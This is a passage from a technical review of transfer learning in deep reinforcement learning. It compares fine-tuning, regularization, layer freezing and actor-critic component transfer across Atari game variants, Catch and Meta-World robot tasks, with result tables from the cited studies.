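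| Freeway, mode 4 | 29.9 | 32.8 | 31.4 | 32.2 |
| Hero, mode 1 | 1,425 | 5,027 | 497 | 4,105 |
| Hero, mode 2 | 326 | 324 | 93 | 211 |
| Breakout, invisible bricks | 67.6 | 55.2 | 69.1 | 96.1 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 754 | 980 | 926 | 1,034 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields and wider cannon | 699 | 907 | 799 | 920 |
| Space Invaders, mode 9 (hidden aliens) | 518 | 568 | 574 | 583 |

Ordinary fine-tuning beat training from scratch for the same 50 million frames in seven of the nine variants, although the margin in Breakout was tiny. It did much worse in both Hero variants. Regularization before transfer raised the fine-tuned score in all nine variants, and fine-tuning then beat training from scratch in every variant except Hero's mode 2.

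The large gains in Freeway's mode 1 probably come more from exploration than from skill at dodging cars. A fresh agent so rarely crosses the road in this mode that it hardly ever sees a reward. An agent that starts from the old network is biased towards going up, so it finds rewards sooner and can learn from them. Farebrother and colleagues compare this bias to optimistic starting values, which helped in the same way in the corridor.

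Regularized agents transferred better than unregularized ones, even though they were worse at the original game. In default Breakout, they scored 34.1 after 50 million frames, compared with 72.5 for the unregularized agents. In default Hero, they scored 6,506, compared with 9,034.

The early scores in Breakout with invisible bricks suggest one way regularization helps. The unregularized agent scored 43.4 before fine-tuning. After 10 million frames of fine-tuning, its score had dropped to 11.5, below the 17.7 of an agent trained from scratch for the same number of frames, though it later climbed to 69.1. The regularized agent started lower, at 31.0, but had reached 48.2 after the same amount of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning without regularization seems to have damaged a partly useful policy before rebuilding it. The reward never changed, so conflicting goals cannot explain the drop.

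Two details weaken these results. The Hero scores varied widely between runs. In mode 1, the standard deviation was 2,193 for regularized fine-tuning and 1,755 for training from scratch, with only five runs each. The researchers chose the strength of the regularization partly from zero-shot scores in Freeway's modes 1 and 4, so the Freeway gains, unlike those in the other games, are not an independent test.

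Regularization can also target the features. *Learning Distinguishable Representations in Deep Q-Networks for Linear Transfer* (2025) adds a term to DQN's loss that penalizes positive correlations between features, so that each one carries different information. A linear Q-learner then used these features on a new task and adapted well, even to slightly modified rewards. Like the two-feature network in the corridor, the linear learner has to compute new values from the old features, so this is closer to a direct test of whether features remain useful when the reward changes.

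### Which layers are worth keeping

DQN's network has three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, the last of which outputs the action values. Farebrother and colleagues expected that the early layers would hold general features and that the late ones might be better learned afresh, because values depend on the variant. They tested this by copying only some of the layers of a regularized agent, giving the rest random weights and training everything for 50 million frames:

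| Variant | Convolutional layers kept | All but the output layer kept | Whole network kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, mode 1 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 25.4 |
| Freeway, mode 1, harder | 0.0 | 10.0 | 25.4 |
| Freeway, mode 4 | 30.4 | 30.7 | 32.2 |
| Hero, mode 1 | 1,949 | 3,085 | 4,105 |
| Hero, mode 2 | 455 | 308 | 211 |
| Breakout, invisible bricks | 63.7 | 89.1 | 96.1 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 998 | 990 | 1,034 |
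| Space Invaders, moving shields and wider cannon | 836 | 883 | 920 |
| Space Invaders, mode 9 | 581 | 587 | 583 |

Keeping the whole network was usually best, though the reason seems to differ between games. In Space Invaders with moving shields, the convolutional layers alone supplied most of the benefit. The agent scored 754 when trained from scratch, 998 when it kept only those layers, and 1,034 when it kept the whole network. In Freeway's mode 1, randomizing just the output layer cut the score from 25.4 to 4.9. That layer stores the preference for going up, and without that preference the agent must again search for rare rewards with a random policy.

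In Hero's mode 2, the order was reversed, and the agent did better the more of its network the researchers randomized. The agent that kept only its convolutional layers scored 455, compared with 326 for training from scratch, though the standard deviations of 170 and 130 make this gap uncertain. The early features may have been useful in this mode while the later layers hurt performance. If later layers are specific to the old goal, we would expect them to hurt after a change of reward, but Hero's scoring was the same in both modes. The values an agent learns can also be tied to the places it has visited, and mode 2 starts the agent far beyond any level it had reached before.

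### Every variant of three games

Rusu and colleagues tested a much larger set, all 72 variants of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway. They used an agent called Rainbow-IQN, which adds several later improvements to DQN and estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. For each variant, they trained a specialist from scratch for 200 million steps. They then fine-tuned the specialist from the default game on every other variant for 10 million steps, and trained new agents for the same number of steps as a baseline.

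In their tables, the fine-tuned agent outscored the one trained from scratch in 67 of the 69 non-default variants. In 15 of those, it also beat the specialist trained on that variant for 200 million steps. These gains came without dropout or L2 regularization, so positive transfer between variants does not require either.

Comparisons with specialists need care because the researchers also searched again for good learning rates and loosened the limit on the size of each update before fine-tuning. In a same-task control with these new settings, another 10 million steps on the default version of Space Invaders raised the specialist's score from 2,168 points to 33,090. The agent transferred to the variant with moving shields reached 8,950 points, more than five times the score of that variant's own specialist, and some of that gain probably came from the new settings too.

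The specialists were also weak in timed Breakout. In one of its variants, the default agent scored 117 with no further training, while the specialist scored 72 after 200 million steps and a fresh agent scored 82 after 10 million. Longer training on the variant had apparently lowered the score, so the default agent's advantage reflects poor training on the new variant as much as successful transfer of the old skill. Fine-tuning slightly lowered the default agent's score, to 112.

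Hiding the bricks lowered performance far more than changing the scoring rules did. With invisible bricks, the fine-tuned agent scored 70 points, while a specialist scored 247. The specialist's score shows that an agent can learn to play well without seeing the bricks. The default agent had presumably relied on seeing them and needed more than 10 million steps to learn to play without doing so.

When Rusu and colleagues tested every specialist on every variant of its game without fine-tuning, many variants had a better source than the default game, especially variants that combined several modifications. Choosing at random among the three best sources in each episode gave a median of over 40% of the specialist's score in all three games. Finding those three, though, requires testing every specialist on the new variant. In Breakout, choosing at random from all the specialists did worse than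 using the default agent.

The researchers used only two random seeds for each combination of settings, though the large number of variants partly makes up for this. They reported the top three agents from each search and acknowledge that picking the best runs can inflate scores. Their results show what fine-tuning can achieve with good settings, which may be better than a single run with standard settings would produce.

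### Transfer between different games

Moving an agent to a different game changes the images, dynamics and reward together, and often the meaning of the actions. Sabatelli and Geurts (2021), in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, fine-tuned agents across pairs of ten Atari games, using two algorithms: double DQN, and DQV, which learns state values alongside action values. They replaced the output layer with random weights each time and measured

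$$r = \frac{A_{\text{transfer}} - A_{\text{scratch}}}{A_{\text{scratch}}}$$

where $A$ is the area under the learning curve. A positive $r$ means that the earlier training helped.

For DQV, $r$ was positive in 28 of 90 pairs. For double DQN, it was positive in 35 of 90 but reached 0.1 in only seven of those. The target game mattered more than the source game. All source games helped DQV learn Fishing Derby and hurt it on Pong and Bank Heist. Transfer was also asymmetric. Going from Boxing to Fishing Derby gave 0.55, while the reverse gave −0.89. The most extreme values, down to −3.08, come from Pong, in which scores can be negative. The ratio can fall below −1 only when the two areas have opposite signs, so these figures exaggerate the harm.

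Tyo and Lipton (2020), in *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, found a similar asymmetry among Berzerk, Krull and River Raid using Rainbow, another improved version of DQN. They copied the first two or four of the network's five layers and either froze or fine-tuned them, with three runs per setting. Transfer sped up learning in Krull, made little difference in Berzerk and was mostly harmful in River Raid. They suggest that transfer from simple games to complex ones may help more than the reverse, but three games are too few to establish this.

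In their most telling experiment, they copied four layers of a trained River Raid agent, froze them and retrained only the output layer on the same game. The new agent failed to learn a useful policy, even though the original agent's output layer would have worked with those frozen layers.

### Failure to transfer to the same task

Sabatelli and Geurts studied this kind of failure more closely in Catch, a small game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball for a reward of 1 per catch. They made three variants: one with a smaller paddle, one with random noise around the paddle and ball, and one with the picture flipped. DQN learned all four versions well from scratch. When they randomized each trained agent's output layer and fine-tuned the agent on each of the other versions, all 12 transfers were negative.

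They next transferred each agent to the same version of Catch. If they froze the old layers and trained only the new output layer, the agent recovered almost at once, and $r$ was positive in all four versions. Fine-tuning the whole network gave the following results:

| Version of Catch | Output layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Smaller paddle | 0.14 | −0.22 |
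| Added noise | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Flipped picture | 0.06 | −0.24 |

Even the 0.39 overstates how well transfer worked, because the fine-tuned agent learned quickly but then leveled off at catching about 80% of the balls, compared with nearly 100% for the agent trained from scratch. The old features were good enough for near-perfect play in each version, but full fine-tuning damaged them.

Sabatelli and Geurts attribute this to a mismatch between the trained layers and the random output layer. In their account, the two parts of a Q-network normally develop together, but when a random output layer makes large errors, training changes the features as well as the output layer. To test this, they joined a well-trained output layer to features that full fine-tuning had damaged. The combined network improved at first, then got worse, and finally learned steadily, which they interpret as the two parts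 becoming mismatched and then adjusting to each other again. The experiment supports their explanation, but loss of plasticity or an unsuitable learning rate could also cause a temporary drop in performance.

A final version of Catch changed only the reward, which the agent now received only after catching five balls in a row. An agent trained from scratch learned nothing because it almost never saw a reward, but an agent already trained on the original game learned this version too. This was the only experiment to change the reward alone, and it gave one of the clearest cases of positive transfer. The change favored transfer because the new goal requires exactly the old skill.

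### Restoring a skill by translating the images

Gamrian and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* that an agent can retain a skill it appears to have lost. They used A3C, an actor-critic method that runs many copies of the agent in parallel, and made purely visual changes to Breakout, such as adding a rectangle or diagonal lines to the background. An agent that scored 302 in the normal game scored between 0 and 3 in the altered versions.

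Fine-tuning did not help, regardless of which layers were kept, frozen or randomized. At best, it took as long as training from scratch. In the variant with an added rectangle, agents trained from scratch reliably passed 300 points, while agents that started from trained weights struggled to reach 200 within the same 60 million frames.

The researchers then kept the policy fixed and trained a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, to turn each frame of the altered game into the matching frame of the normal one. The network learned from unpaired images of the two games and needed 100,000 frames from the altered game. With translated frames, the unchanged agent scored between 300 and 362. The policy already worked for the altered game, but fine-tuning had failed to connect it to the new images.

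The method worked less well on Road Fighter, a driving game whose levels share the same rules but have different scenery and roads. An agent that had mastered level 1 scored 0 on the next three. With translation, it scored 5,350 on levels 2 and 3 and 2,050 on level 4, using about 250,000 frames of each new level. Training from scratch needed 12 to 31 million frames to match those scores. The agent still drove fast and recovered from crashes, but it often hit other cars because they were missing from the translated images.

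This is strong evidence that negative transfer can hide reusable skill, but it concerns changes in observations, not rewards. If a new reward favored missing the ball, an image translator could not redirect the paddle.

### Recent tests on modified games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested trained agents on versions of Atari games that should be easier than the originals. They used HackAtari, software that edits a game's memory while the game runs and offers more than 224 variations of 33 games. In one Freeway variant, all the cars stand still, and in one Pong variant, the opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent.

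Researchers tested DQN, PPO and several other algorithms on one variation of each of 15 games, without further training. Human volunteers played the same variations after practicing the originals, and they improved on 13. The agents' scores mostly fell sharply. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents, lost more than half of its score on ten games. In Pong, the scores fell because agents had learned to position themselves based on the opponent's paddle, which normally tracks the ball, instead of the ball itself.

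Blüml and colleagues call such agents misaligned because they choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. In Pong, though, the agent relies on a misleading cue and may be pursuing the same goal as before. The researchers did no fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether these agents could learn the simpler games quickly.

In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained DQN, PPO and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that learns a distribution of returns, on Breakout, Pong or Space Invaders for 10 million steps. They then randomized the output layers and continued training on another of the three games, using three seeds. Over the first 20 million steps on the new game, DQN and QR-DQN mostly benefited from the earlier training, while PPO mostly showed no transfer or negative transfer. The researchers limited training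 on the first game because deep agents can overfit or lose plasticity when trained for longer.

Their explanation comes from measuring which situations each network represents similarly. In a maze, DQN gave similar representations to places that mirrored each other in both layout and reward, while PPO gave similar representations to places where the best action was the same. SARSA, which learns values but collects its data as PPO does, behaved like DQN, so the difference seems to come from learning values. Features that group mirror-image situations could help in another game with the same symmetry. DQN's best transfer was from Space Invaders to Breakout, which share a symmetry, and its clear failure was from Space Invaders to Pong, where the symmetry runs in the other direction.

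Halvagal and colleagues point out that this link is only a correlation. It also doesn't imply that DQN's features would still work under a new reward. Two mirrored places count as equivalent only if they earn the same rewards. If a new reward favored one side of the maze, DQN would have to separate places it had learned to treat alike, just as PPO would have to separate places that used to require the same action.

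Software for a more direct test already exists. According to *HackAtari* (2024), the suite it introduced can change the reward alone, for example to encourage peaceful play in a shooting game. An agent trained to shoot aliens would then need to use its knowledge of their movements to avoid shooting them. None of the Atari experiments above fine-tunes an agent on a change like this.

### Why the verdicts differ

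Rusu and colleagues found positive transfer in a large majority of cases, while Sabatelli and Geurts concluded that deep Q-networks "barely" transfer. Differences between the tasks explain part of the disagreement, since variants of one game have far more in common than Pong and Bank Heist do. They don't explain all of it, because Sabatelli and Geurts also saw negative transfer between nearly identical versions of Catch.

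The treatment of the output layer probably explains part of the difference in results. Rusu and colleagues fine-tuned the default agent's network directly, and Farebrother and colleagues kept the output layer in their main experiment, where every variant used the same 18 actions. Sabatelli and Geurts, Tyo and Lipton, and Halvagal and colleagues all randomized it. Randomizing the output layer discards the old policy, along with any help it gives with exploration, and may also damage the layers below. In Farebrother and colleagues' comparison, it hurt performance in Freeway but did little harm in Space Invaders.

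Hyperparameter tuning probably matters as well. Rusu and colleagues searched for the best fine-tuning settings for each variant, including learning rates as low as $10^{-7}$. A low learning rate limits the damage that early errors can do to old features. Farebrother and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00025 throughout, and in Hero their unregularized fine-tuned agents did worse than agents trained from scratch. Regularization improved those results, but no experiment here compares regularization with a carefully tuned learning rate.

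Whether fine-tuning outperforms training from scratch can depend on the length of training. In Breakout with invisible bricks, ordinary fine-tuning was behind training from scratch after 10 million frames and slightly ahead after 50 million. In Hero's mode 1, regularized fine-tuning scored 323 points after 10 million frames, compared with 327 for training from scratch, but had almost three times the score of training from scratch after 50 million. Long training on the first game can also reduce zero-shot transfer, as the Freeway curve indicates.

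The number of variants in which fine-tuning wins also depends on the baseline. Without regularization, Farebrother's fine-tuned agents beat agents trained from scratch in seven of nine variants when both had the same amount of new data. When the agents trained from scratch instead got 100 million frames, matching the fine-tuned agents' total, fine-tuning won in only four variants without regularization and six with it.

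The effect of the algorithm is harder to isolate. Halvagal and colleagues compared DQN and PPO on the same transfers and found that DQN did better, and Gamrian and Goldberg's failures came from an actor-critic method. But Sabatelli and Geurts got poor results from three kinds of deep Q-network, so learning values instead of a policy does not guarantee transfer. Advice on freezing layers also conflicts, since freezing rescued DQN in Catch but ruined Rainbow in River Raid.

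## Which parts of an actor-critic agent carry over

Randomizing DQN's output layer discards both its value estimates and its policy. An actor-critic agent stores these in separate networks, so researchers can keep one, reset the other and measure how much each contributes to learning a new task.

### What each part of SAC keeps from the old reward

The critic is the part of the agent that depends most directly on the old reward. In the main experiments below, it has four hidden layers (the body) and an output layer (the head). The body computes features that helped predict the old return. Some of these features, such as the distance between a robot's gripper and an object, could be useful under many rewards. The head combines the features into a single value, so its weights reflect how much each feature mattered under the old reward and how large the old values were.

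The actor also has a body and a head, but its head outputs a distribution over actions. The actor does not estimate reward, and it retains the old goal only as a tendency to choose actions that used to earn reward. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) points out that the actor also influences the critic, because its choices enter the critic's training targets and determine what data both networks learn from.

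If only the reward changes, the transitions in the replay buffer still correctly describe what each action does, although their reward labels are outdated. Training on the new task normally starts with data from random actions, which carry over nothing from the old task. If the old actor collects this data instead, it comes from places where the old goal led the agent, but it has correct labels for the new reward.

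### One hundred pairs of robot tasks

The fullest test of these parts uses a benchmark from *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021). It consists of ten Meta-World tasks, in which a robot arm hammers, closes a faucet, presses a handle, closes a window, unplugs a peg, places an object on a shelf, pulls with a stick and pushes objects in three ways. In every task, the agent observes 12 numbers giving the positions of the gripper, one or two objects and the goal. Each action is four numbers that move and close the gripper.

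Transfer between these tasks doesn't isolate a change of reward, because the objects and therefore the dynamics change too. A faucet turns when the arm pushes it, while a loose object slides. The observations keep their format, but the same numbers can describe a window in one task and a peg in another. The old and new reward functions also partly overlap, since many of them reward reaching an object, grasping it and moving it to a target.

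In their later study, Wołczyk and colleagues trained SAC on one task for a million steps and then on a second for another million. They covered all 100 ordered pairs of ten tasks, including each task paired with itself, and ran each setting with ten random seeds. For the second task, they either carried over each part of the agent or started it afresh. To carry over exploration, they collected the first 10,000 steps of data with the old policy instead of random actions. They counted transfer as positive or negative only when the 90% confidence interval excluded zero.

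| Carried over | Average forward transfer | Positive pairs | Negative pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, with a new head | 0.20 | 54 | 5 |
| Critic, with its old head | 0.15 | 41 | 19 |
| Actor, with a new head | 0.06 | 30 | 5 |
| Actor, with its old head | 0.12 | 37 | 1 |
| Exploration policy | 0.09 | 28 | 9 |
| Actor and critic, with new heads | 0.27 | 58 | 4 |
| Critic, with a new head, and exploration policy | 0.30 | 64 | 2 |
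| All three, with new heads | 0.35 | 70 | 1 |

The critic contributed more than the actor and the exploration policy combined. On average, it closed a fifth of the gap between training from scratch and perfect success.

The separate effects of the three parts add up to 0.35, the same as the transfer from carrying over all three together. When Wołczyk and colleagues fitted a simple sum to every combination, its error was at most 5% of the measured transfer. They found this surprising because SAC's networks depend so heavily on each other, and they left it unexplained.

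Carrying over the optimizer's running statistics, which it uses to scale each weight's updates, barely helped (0.02). Giving the old replay buffer to an otherwise fresh agent did harm (−0.82).

### Old and new heads

Keeping the old head helped the actor but hurt the critic. An actor with a new head starts with essentially random behavior, so the transfer of 0.06 in the table comes from its features alone. An actor that keeps its old head starts the new task with its old policy, and transfer doubles to 0.12. Only one of the 100 pairs showed clearly negative transfer with the old head, so starting from behavior the arm had learned for a different purpose rarely hurt.

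Keeping the critic's old output head lowered average transfer from 0.20 to 0.15 and raised the number of task pairs with negative transfer from 5 to 19. This fits the goal-specific explanation, which predicts that what the critic learned from the old reward does the most harm near its outputs. However, rewards in the benchmark also differ in scale, so an old head would produce values of the wrong size even if both tasks favored the same behavior. The experiment doesn't show whether the harm came from the old goal or the old reward scale.

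Once the critic and exploration policy also carried over, the choice of actor head made little difference, with transfer at 0.36 for the old head and 0.35 for a new one. The first data came from the old policy in both cases, which may have made keeping the old head redundant.

### Transfer from a task to itself

The ten same-task pairs show what the training procedure itself costs. In the 2021 benchmark study, Wołczyk and colleagues carried over both networks with new heads and found an average same-task transfer of only 0.38. They then changed one part of the procedure at a time:

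| Procedure on the repeated task | Average forward transfer |
|---|---|
| New heads, empty buffer, random first actions | 0.38 |
| Old heads, empty buffer, random first actions | 0.38 |
| Old heads, old buffer kept, random first actions | 0.58 |
| Old heads, empty buffer, no random first actions | 0.61 |

Keeping the old heads made no difference on average, but keeping the replay buffer or avoiding random actions helped greatly. When the basic pushing task was repeated unchanged, transfer was about zero under the standard procedure and 0.64 with the old buffer. The researchers suggest that SAC performs badly when its data shifts suddenly from a skilled policy's actions to random ones. Whatever the cause, a procedure that loses this much on an unchanged task will also make transfer between different goals look worse than it could be.

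Even 0.61 is well below perfect transfer. The researchers did not test keeping the buffer while also avoiding random actions. A score of 1 also requires perfect success on the task, so an agent that levels off at 80% on a difficult task cannot reach it, however much it remembers.

The later study's averages with and without same-task pairs imply that transfer between identical tasks is roughly 0.3 for the critic, 0.15 for the actor and 0.35 for the exploration policy. Between different tasks, it is 0.19, 0.05 and 0.06, respectively. An old exploration policy is therefore most useful when it already solves the new task, while the critic's benefit depends much less on whether the task is the same.

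### Why the critic may help most

The critic was the most useful part, although under the goal-specific reading it should have been the least useful. This has at least three possible explanations.

The critic may have learned features that matter in many tasks. To predict rewards for moving an object, it has to relate the positions of the gripper, the object and the goal, and a new task can reuse those relations with different weights. Or the old values may still be partly correct. If both tasks reward reaching for an object, a critic that assigns high value to reaching will help the new actor learn it sooner. It may also be that what the critic learned about the old task matters very little, and any trained network learns faster than a random one because its weights have a better scale or its units respond more usefully to the inputs.

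The critic's old head did not help, and transfer to the same task was not far better than transfer to other tasks. These results count against the simplest version of value reuse, in which the main benefit comes from the critic's old estimates. Shared reward structure could still have shaped the body's features, in which case a new head would need only a little training to recover the value of reaching.

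Results for individual pairs suggest that much of the benefit is generic. In the 2021 study, average transfer varied about three times as much across second tasks as across first tasks. Transfer to one version of pushing was 0.75 from closing a faucet and 0.47 from the same pushing task. Closing a faucet presumably doesn't teach more about pushing than pushing does. But both tasks involve reaching, so the benefit could come from a general reaching skill or from better starting weights.

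Two controls not included in the study could separate these explanations. An experimenter could train the first critic on meaningless rewards, or shuffle a trained critic's weights within each layer, which would preserve their scale but destroy what the critic had learned. If such a critic still gave a transfer of around 0.2, the benefit would have little to do with skill.

Carrying over the actor and critic together gave a transfer of 0.27, almost exactly the sum of their separate contributions, 0.20 and 0.06. This is evidence against a common explanation for why the actor helps so little, which is that a fresh critic gives poor guidance and quickly ruins a skilled actor. If that were right, carrying over the critic should protect the actor, and the pair should achieve more than the sum. The evidence isn't decisive, because both networks had new heads, so the old policy and the old values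 were missing from the start.

### Freezing the critic

Wołczyk and colleagues froze the critic's body and trained only a new head on top of it for the new task. Transfer averaged −1.29 and was negative for all 100 pairs, which means that the agents learned almost nothing. This suggests that the critic's old features could not be used in the new task without further training.

A change of goal cannot explain this failure, since the ten same-task pairs were also negative, averaging about −1.2. Similarly, the frozen River Raid network could not relearn its own game with a new output layer. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that a critic with a frozen body has large Bellman errors and hinders the actor, which learns from it. Another likely cause is the mix of old and new parts. The frozen features had developed to predict the returns of a skilled policy, but the actor was new, so the critic had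 to estimate returns for an unskilled policy.

The researchers also froze different groups of layers, numbered from the input:

| Frozen layers of the critic | Average forward transfer | Positive pairs | Negative pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 54 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.07 | 33 | 27 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | −0.28 | 14 | 65 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.36 | 18 | 63 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −0.82 | 0 | 92 |
| All four | −1.29 | 0 | 100 |

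Freezing the first two layers did much more harm than freezing the last two. This contradicts the usual expectation that early layers are more general. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that the critic learns abstract skills in its later layers and that a new task requires changes to the early ones. The inputs may also matter. This critic receives a short list of positions and action values, so its first layers combine coordinates rather than process images, and the useful combinations probably differ between turning a faucet and lifting a peg.

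In these results, the old critic was a useful starting point for further training, but most of its layers had to be free to change.

### Longer sequences of tasks

The same pattern appears when an agent learns many tasks in a row. Wołczyk and colleagues trained SAC on the ten tasks in a fixed order, and also on a sequence that goes through them twice. Continual learning methods often limit forgetting by penalizing changes to what the network learned earlier. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Behavioral cloning stores a sample of old states and trains the network to keep giving its old outputs there.

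Applying such a penalty to the critic did not help. Very weak penalties had little effect, and strong ones sharply reduced forward transfer. With behavioral cloning on the ten-task sequence, forward transfer was 0.34 when only the actor had a penalty. It fell to −0.02 as the critic's penalty coefficient rose to 1, and to −0.58 at 100. With EWC, it fell from 0.08 to −1.45 over the full range of coefficients. The critic has to estimate returns for the current task, and a penalty that ties it to earlier estimates interferes with this. The actor can keep old behavior by using separate heads for separate tasks, and the agent doesn't need its value estimates for a task after training on that task ends.

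The researchers also tried different ways of choosing the policy that gathers the first 10,000 steps of each task. The most careful method tries every old policy on the new task and continues with the one that earns the highest return. The comparison includes PackNet, the strongest earlier method on the benchmark, which reserves part of the network for each task and freezes that part afterwards.

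| Method | Source of first data | Forward transfer, ten tasks | Forward transfer, ten tasks repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | Random actions | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| EWC | Random actions | 0.03 | −0.14 |
| EWC | Best old policy | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Behavioral cloning | Random actions | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Behavioral cloning | Old policy chosen at random | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Behavioral cloning | Best old policy | 0.44 | 0.54 |

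ClonEx-SAC combines behavioral cloning of the actor, exploration with the best old policy and an unrestricted critic. On the repeated sequence, it raised forward transfer from PackNet's 0.18 to 0.54 and final success from 80% to 87%. About half of the gain in transfer came from cloning and half from exploration.

However, the figure of 0.54 depends a good deal on repeated tasks. In the second half of that sequence, one of the old policies has already learned the current task, and trying them all is a good way to find that policy. On ten different tasks, choosing the best old policy raised transfer only from 0.41 to 0.44, and the confidence intervals overlap. The gain from cloning remains when no tasks repeat, so it is better evidence of transfer to new goals.

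Old policies are useful for exploration only if the agent still has them. When Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned an agent on one task after another, exploring with the best old policy changed transfer only from 0.20 to 0.21 on the repeated sequence. By the end, that agent averaged 5% success across the tasks, so most of its old policies no longer worked. In the 2021 study, transfer with fine-tuning alone averaged 0.32 over the first ten tasks but only 0.08 when the same tasks were repeated. Its proposed explanations include lost plasticity and poor exploration. A change of goal cannot fully explain the drop, because the agent had already learned every task once.

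To judge how much transfer was possible, the researchers took each task's best result from any single earlier task in the two-task experiments and averaged these results over the sequence. The average was 0.44 for the ten tasks and 0.55 for the repeated sequence, almost the same as ClonEx-SAC achieved. ClonEx-SAC therefore transferred about as well as an agent that always started from its most helpful earlier task. An agent that combined skills from several tasks could in principle do better.

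### Later experiments with resetting and freezing

Later work doesn't consistently favor keeping the critic. *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2025) compares resets in an agent based on TD3, an actor-critic algorithm similar to SAC but without the entropy bonus. Resetting both the actor and the critic before each new task generally gave higher returns and more forward transfer than resetting only one. If the two networks' contributions added up, as in Wołczyk and colleagues' experiments, keeping one should have been better than keeping neither. A mismatch between an old network and a new one may have hurt this agent more than the old network helped. The agent also uses stored demonstrations to guide its exploration, so some of its earlier skill survived outside the networks. The comparison doesn't include keeping both networks, so it doesn't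 show that a full reset is better than ordinary fine-tuning.

*ACCRUE* (2026), a method for training robots on a series of tasks, gives more support to keeping both the actor and the critic. On real robots, inheriting both reduced the robot time needed for each new stage by 31.0% to 68.5%. In simulation, however, resetting the critic lowered forward transfer only from 0.854 to 0.841. The method builds on a pretrained robot policy, so an old critic probably contributes less than it would in an agent that starts from random weights.

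Freezing the value function can help when the goal stays the same. *Simulation Distillation* (2026) describes a model-based agent that learns in simulation and then adapts to a real robot, where the dynamics differ but the task does not. Letting the value function change during adaptation caused catastrophic forgetting, because the agent had to relearn long-term consequences from a small amount of real data. Freezing it was a good choice because the old values were still mostly correct. After a change of reward, freezing it would preserve values that are wrong for the new task.

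Model-based agents also have more parts to carry over than model-free agents. In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023), an agent explored without a task reward and then learned Crafter, a survival game. Both the dynamics model and the policy it learned while exploring contributed to transfer. These results cannot show how much a model-free agent's actor or critic would contribute alone.

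Resetting a critic can slow learning for reasons other than lost knowledge. Balloch (2024) argues this in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* for Dreamer, a model-based agent whose actor and critic learn from imagined experience. If the agent keeps a trained world model but gets a new actor and critic, the new actor behaves randomly. Its imagined experience therefore stays near the starting position, where the model correctly predicts almost no reward. The new critic's errors are then small even though it knows nothing about the task, so it learns slowly. The argument assumes that rewards are rare near the start, so it applies less well to the dense rewards of Continual World. Still, it suggests that a poor result after a critic reset may not prove that the old critic contained useful knowledge.

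### Features trained without the old reward

None of the component studies above changes the reward alone. *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) comes closer. In it, a DQN agent learns to reach one location in a maze, and the experimenters then freeze its features and train a new value network for each of 173 possible goals. The maze and its dynamics stay the same, but moving the goal also changes where episodes end. The experimenters leave out the old value function to keep it from interfering on goals unlike the first. The new value network has two hidden layers, so it can recombine the frozen features in ways that Wołczyk and colleagues' single output layer could not.

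Zhang, Satija and Pineau (2018), in *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning*, learned features without using the old reward. They used 100,000 samples from simulated robots taking random actions to train an encoder, a network that turns the robot's state into features. With it they trained networks that used the features to reconstruct the state, predict the next state and infer the action taken between the two. They then froze the encoder and trained an actor and a critic on its features. The agent is still model-free in these experiments because it doesn't use the predictions to plan.

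To test a change of reward alone, they reversed the sign of the reward, so that a robot that used to earn reward for moving forward now earned it for moving backward. They trained a new actor and critic on the frozen encoder and compared them with A3C, the parallel actor-critic method from the Breakout image-translation experiments. The scores below use the original reward, so a more negative score is better:

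| Robot | New actor and critic on frozen encoder | Fine-tuned A3C | A3C from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | −86.3 | 0.6 | −4.6 |
| Ant (four-legged) | −908 | −11.8 | 2.2 |

Features trained without a reward clearly remained useful when the reward was reversed. In the ant, the advantage also remained when the researchers made the body denser and damped its joints at the same time, with scores of −366 for the frozen encoder and −50.8 for fine-tuned A3C. However, the original reward includes a penalty for large actions, and reversing the reward turns that penalty into a bonus. Some of the −908 may therefore come from forceful movement of any kind, so the score is not a reliable measure of backward speed.

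The poor results for fine-tuning are harder to interpret. On the original reward, A3C scored only 24.3 with the ant, compared with 508 for an actor and critic on the frozen encoder, so it had little skill to transfer. With the swimmer, A3C learned to move forward fairly well, scoring 55.4 compared with 68, but fine-tuning failed to teach it to move backward. A3C trained from scratch on the reversed reward also failed, even though it had never been trained to move forward, so the fine-tuned agent's failure is weak evidence that its swimming skill was tied to moving forward.

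## Pretraining without reward and then fine-tuning

In the reward-reversal experiment, only the robot's reward changed, but most of the agents had learned too little beforehand to show whether their skills would transfer. In a larger body of work, the reward changes after much longer training. The agent first explores using an intrinsic reward that it computes from its own experience, such as a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The experimenter then replaces the intrinsic reward with a task reward and fine-tunes the agent. The robot's body, the dynamics and the observations stay the same, so only the reward changes.

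Even without a task reward, the way episodes end can give the agent a hint about the later task. In many walking tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated environments, an episode ends when the robot falls over. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) points out that the agent therefore learns to stay upright during pretraining. The paper's own experiments use episodes of fixed length.

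Unlike the goal of an ordinary earlier task, an intrinsic reward also usually changes as the agent learns. For example, a place stops being novel after enough visits, and the agent moves on. The policy at the end of pretraining therefore reflects whatever the agent found rewarding most recently.

### Three families of intrinsic reward

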